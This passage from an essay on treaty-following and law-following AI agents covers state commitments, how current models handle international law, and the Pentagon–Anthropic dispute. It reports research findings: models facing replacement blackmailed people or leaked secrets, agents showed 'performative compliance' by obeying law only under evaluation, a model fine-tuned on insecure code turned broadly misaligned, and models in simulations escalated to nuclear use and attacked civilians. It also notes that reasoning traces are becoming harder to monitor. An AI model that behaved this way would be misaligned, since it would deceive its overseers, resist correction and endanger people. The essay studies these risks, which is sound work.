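A state that expected to become dominant might install treaty-following agents while it still needed other states' cooperation. It might promise weaker states a share of the benefits of AI in return, but they would have reason to doubt the promise, since nobody could enforce it once the gap in power had grown. Agents that could not break the agreement would make the promise more believable, and *Treaty-Following AI* suggests that such commitments could become nearly irrevocable.

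It is optimistic to expect treaty-following AI to bind a dominant state. Whoever controls a system can usually retrain or replace it, and a dominant state would control its own systems. Special chips could make this harder, but such a state could probably build chips without the restriction. Foreign inspectors might discover the change, but they could do nothing about it. Treaty-following AI would still make the state's promise somewhat harder to break, because leaders would have to order the limit removed, and that order could leak or end up in court.

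The better reasons to keep the limit are domestic. Politicians who may lose the next election have reason to fear what their opponents could do with a government full of henchmen. A legislature might therefore write the limit into a statute, as Congress did with the rules on interrogation. A fixed set of forbidden actions would also help protect leaders from their own systems, by reducing the risk that a hacked or badly designed agent starts a conflict nobody ordered.

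Removing the limit could also have side effects. Jan Betley and colleagues (*Emergent Misalignment*, 2025) trained a model to write insecure computer code without telling the user. The model then gave harmful answers on unrelated subjects and sometimes said that AI should enslave humans. A government that trained its agents to ignore treaties might likewise make them less reliable in other ways. If the legal check were a separate filter, the government could perhaps avoid this by switching it off without training the agents to prefer breaches. The argument therefore favours building the law into an agent's general character.

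### How far current models respect legal limits

AI models already show considerable knowledge of international law. In 2025 researchers anonymously submitted AI-written arguments to the Jessup competition, a leading international law contest for students. *Treaty-Following AI* reports that their scores ranged from average to superior, with some nearly perfect, although judges found the legal analysis weaker than the organization. Deeks and the legal scholar Duncan Hollis tested models on customary law. The models could describe its two-part test, and their conclusions looked plausible. But when asked how they had reached those conclusions, the models turned out to have used sources such as reports by non-profit groups rather than evidence of what states did and believed.

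An AI system may also know the law but not follow it under pressure. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of the games, though all-out nuclear attacks were rare. No model surrendered or gave in fully to its opponent. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in games without a fixed end but escalated sharply when it faced a deadline, much as players in a repeated game defect when they know which round is the last.

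Payne studied strategy rather than obedience to law, and the models were playing a game that invited escalation. Using nuclear weapons is also not clearly illegal in every case. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that it would generally violate the laws of war, but could not decide whether it would be unlawful in extreme self-defence. The result is still evidence against the hope that models absorb the taboo on nuclear weapons simply from training on what people have written about it.

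Toby Drinkall tested the laws of war more directly in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025). Three models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1, chose targets in 90 simulated conflicts. All three sometimes attacked civilian objects, which the law forbids, and the share of simulations with such attacks ranged from about 17% to 67%. The models also tolerated more civilian deaths as the conflicts went on. Newer models have since replaced all three. None of the three was designed to refuse unlawful attacks, so the test doesn't show how well such a design would work. In *The Double Black Box*, a podcast about the book of the same name (Rozenshtein, Deeks and Patja 2025), Deeks doubted that anyone could confidently say autonomous systems would comply with the laws of armed conflict.

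Testing could also make an agent seem more law-abiding than it is. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, warns of "performative compliance", in which an agent follows the law during evaluation and breaks it once oversight weakens. In earlier safety tests, leading models facing replacement had blackmailed people or leaked secrets, often against direct instructions. Performative compliance would raise the same doubt about AI agents that AI dominance raises about states, namely whether they will obey the law when no one can make them.

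Inspectors could look for such agents by reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts, but this reasoning does not always show how the model reached its answer. The UK AI Security Institute also reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that the most advanced models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Some limits on governments' use of AI have come from the companies that make it, but those limits have weakened. Erskine and Miller describe how OpenAI dropped its general ban on military uses in January 2024, though it still prohibited weapons development. In February 2025 Google dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons. Meta kept a ban in its published policy while allowing defence companies to adapt its models. Anthropic began supplying American defence and intelligence agencies through the data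 company Palantir in November 2024, but kept some limits of its own.

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to seek contracts that allowed "any lawful use" of AI. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions. At the end of February Hegseth announced he was designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label intended for suppliers that could expose the military to sabotage or spying. Within hours OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the Pentagon. A government that dislikes one supplier's conditions can go to another, much as a president can look for a more agreeable lawyer.

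The government reasonably argued that voters elect a president, not a software company, and that existing law already governs surveillance and weapons. Commanders also need to know that a system will work during an operation, whatever its maker thinks of the mission. Anthropic replied that current AI was not reliable enough to choose and attack targets without human involvement. It also argued that surveillance law did not yet account for AI's ability to assemble a detailed picture of a person's life from data the government may legally buy.

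The courts have split. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November. Because the two rulings concern different laws, both could stand.

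The dispute was about a company's policy, not obedience to law. In principle, a demand for "any lawful use" is compatible with law-following AI, which would refuse only unlawful uses. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that laws are a more legitimate basis for limits than a company's values, because elected legislatures make the laws. But if the executive branch alone decides what is lawful, its AI agents would never refuse anything it had approved.

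The appeals court's reasoning could cause more trouble for treaty-following AI. If an American company's influence over a model is a security risk, a government could make a stronger case on the same grounds against a limit that foreign states helped design and want to inspect. Congress could answer part of this objection by writing the limit into American law and having American inspectors check it. The president would still command the agencies that run the software, so the inspectors would need access that the executive branch could not withdraw.
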